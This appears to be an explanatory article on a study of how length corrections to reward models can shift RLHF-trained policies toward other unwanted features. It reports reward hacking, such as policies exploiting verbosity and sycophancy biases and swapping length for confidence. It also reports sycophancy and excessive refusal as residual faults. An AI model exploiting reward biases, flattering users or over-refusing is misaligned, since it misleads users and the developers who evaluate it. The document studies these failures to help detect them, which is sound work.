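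Confidence is only one of the features that might change. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an audit of the same Skywork reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who tested 17 attributes and found 10 that the reward model favoured but a strong judge model disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. The paper also cites Miao and colleagues (2025), who retested the PPO length penalty from Singhal and colleagues on three newer models. The judged win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. Miao and colleagues did not compare refusals with those of an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may not have caused the excess.

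### The possible outcomes

An evaluator classifies a length correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward. The classification depends on whether answer quality changed and whether any unwanted feature other than length changed.

| Quality of the answers | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
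| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether a substitution counts as harmful or neutral can depend on the quality measure. The strongest penalty in the experiment was a harmful substitution when measured by TriviaQA accuracy, but the same policies would show a neutral one if measured by MMLU accuracy.

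The definitions count a change in either direction, so a correction that improved quality and also made the policy less sycophantic would count as a "contaminated" success, although nobody would object to it. Reports should therefore give the direction and size of each change as well as the label.

Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes something useful, such as the extra detail in a longer answer. To find out which, a developer can apply the correction at partial strength, such as 25%, 50% and 75%. If one of these gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removes useful information at any strength.

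Whether a correction works can also depend on the data used to fit it. Human raters and judge models may link length to other features differently, so a correction fitted to one group's labels may succeed while one fitted to the other's fails.

### Why tests on fixed answers are not enough

Many corrections estimate the effect of length on reward in a fixed set of answers and subtract it. A test on the same answers will then find little or no length effect, whatever happens in training. The policy learns from its own answers, where length may relate differently to reward, confidence and quality.

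The impossibility theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that the same reward model, correction and test data can lead to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the reference model. No score computed from the test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer.

The proof constructs an example. Answers have three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length completely. In the test data the features are unrelated. The four reference models write answers whose features follow bell curves with equal spreads but different correlations. By the covariance rule, removing length changes each other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. With β =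 1, the results are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test data are the same in every row, so every score based on them is the same too.

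The proof assumes that training reaches the best policy under the KL-penalised objective and that the reference models' answers differ from the test answers. If the test answers come from the reference model, a developer who knows β can weight each one by exp(*r*/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely produces.

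The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Fixed tests have some predictive value. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-*n* sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. A fixed test is therefore useful for discarding weak reward models, but it cannot show that a correction worked.

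Ranking accuracy also misses changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, each answer keeps its rank and accuracy stays the same, but training then behaves as if β had doubled. The policy may then write shorter answers only because it has stayed closer to the reference model. Comparing the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction reveals such a change in scale.

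A second theorem shows that an evaluator can identify the outcome of a correction if they also have answers from two trained policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The average changes in quality and in each unwanted feature between the two policies are enough, because they define the outcomes. The same comparison works for DPO, using policies trained with and without the correction.

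The proof's conditions are hard to meet in practice. The evaluator needs a good measure of quality and a complete list of unwanted features, and nobody has such a list. A test can therefore show at most that the policy did not replace length with another unwanted feature that was measured. Averages can also hide changes, for example if a policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

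### Two published corrections on five reward models

*Reward Bias Substitution* also retests two corrections that developers can apply to a finished reward model: the post-hoc calibration from Huang and colleagues and the probe from *One Bias After Another*. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest, with and without each correction. The table shows the within-prompt correlation between reward and length on 512 AlpacaEval instructions. It also shows length-controlled win rates for the answers picked with each correction against those picked without it.

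| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |

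Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers across prompts. But it rose slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116, and best-of-*n* sampling selects among answers to the same prompt. After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers.

On the GSM8K mathematics problems, calibration instead made all four newer models favour longer answers more strongly. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, a drop of about 29 of the 807 problems, while the other models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

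The probe did better on four of the five reward models, but it made the AllenAI model's choices worse. Three of the researchers who ran the retest had also helped develop the probe. The team used calibration at one standard strength and did not tune it for each reward model.

The effects of calibration on win rate were small, and the within-prompt correlation did not predict them well. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest preference for short answers after calibration but also the largest gain in win rate. A correlation near zero therefore does not replace judging the chosen answers. The retest did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so it cannot show whether the losses came from overcorrection or substitution.

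These results do not contradict the gains of 7 to 10 points that Huang and colleagues obtained with DPO, because that study used different reward models and trained its policies instead of using best-of-*n* selection.

### Length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy. To see how length and sycophancy are related, the researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, so an answer that sided with the poster was probably sycophantic.

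Answers that a judge model classed as endorsing the post author's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the post. Six of the eight models showed this pattern in their raw averages. If the link holds during training, a length penalty would tend to make a policy more sycophantic.

The link depends on how sycophancy is measured. Each model also gave a one-word verdict, in reply to a separate question, on whether the author was at fault. Answers from models that cleared the author were only 15 characters shorter, which could be due to chance. The two measures agreed on 72% of answers. An abstract on the ICML conference site describes a link that reverses direction when human and model judges disagree, but the full paper supports only the results given here.

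Other work suggests the opposite. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that training a policy to exploit a reward model's bias toward either verbosity or sycophancy increased both. The GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it tested whether the policy gave way when challenged, not whether it agreed with the user from the start. Developers therefore cannot assume that a length correction will raise or lower sycophancy, and have to measure it after each correction.

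### Thirty published corrections

In a survey of 30 published works on correcting reward or preference biases, many of them about length, none reported enough evidence to establish success as the second theorem defines it.

- Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, calibration and the probe, the evidence comes from the retest.
- Twelve showed better answers from the trained policy or from best-of-*n* sampling, but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. They include ODIN, RRM, the fitted curve from Zhao and colleagues and the response-conditioned method from Cai and colleagues.
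- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers.

None of the 30 studies measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. This does not mean that the corrections failed, because most of the studies had a narrower aim, such as better answers at a given length, and several achieved it.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Length-regularised DPO is among the five because its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45% at β = 0.05. Park and colleagues said this drop was not statistically significant, but the survey estimates that it was. With 256 answers per policy, an 11-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be significant if it were the only comparison. But the study tested several settings, and some differences of that size will occur by chance across many comparisons.

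The survey also reports two later tests in which ODIN did not beat an ordinary reward model. In one, the ODIN policy scored below its starting model, so the training run may have failed.

### A test procedure

The recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution* can be turned into a test that a developer runs before adopting a correction.

1. Choose the measures and tolerances before training. The list should include length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and preferably formatting and refusals. Correctness needs free-form questions as well as multiple-choice ones, because only the free-form questions revealed the loss in the GRPO experiment.
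2. Choose at least two reference models from different model families, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.
3. For each reference model, train one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, with the same prompts, β and number of steps. Repeat both with several random seeds.
4. Test all the policies on the same new prompts. Known answers are the best standard for correctness. Where a judge model is necessary, its instructions should differ from those behind the reward, or it may share the reward model's biases.
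5. Report every change with its interval, separately for each reference model. Include the standard deviation of the rewards and the within-prompt correlation with length, before and after the correction.
6. If quality falls, repeat the test with the correction at partial strength.
7. Estimate the correction again from a second dataset with a different kind of rater, and check whether the outcome stays the same.

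Best-of-*n* sampling can serve as a first test because it takes less compute than a training run. A developer can sample 64 answers per prompt, select the best one with the original reward model and again with the corrected one, and compare the selected answers on every measure in the list. Sampling cannot reveal behaviors that appear only after many training steps, so a correction that passes still needs at least a short training run.

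The tolerances matter because a noisy test can miss a real change. *Reward Bias Substitution* by default treats a change as zero if it lies within the margin of error, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. With *λ* at 4, for example, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 47% to 57%, which includes the original 56% but also allows for a loss of 9 points. A stricter rule is to accept "no change" only if the whole interval for the difference lies within the tolerance, such as 2 points either way.

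Measuring many features raises the risk of false positives. If a developer checks ten unrelated features at the usual 95% confidence level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Training new policies with fresh seeds and measuring only the features that appeared to change would show which changes are real.
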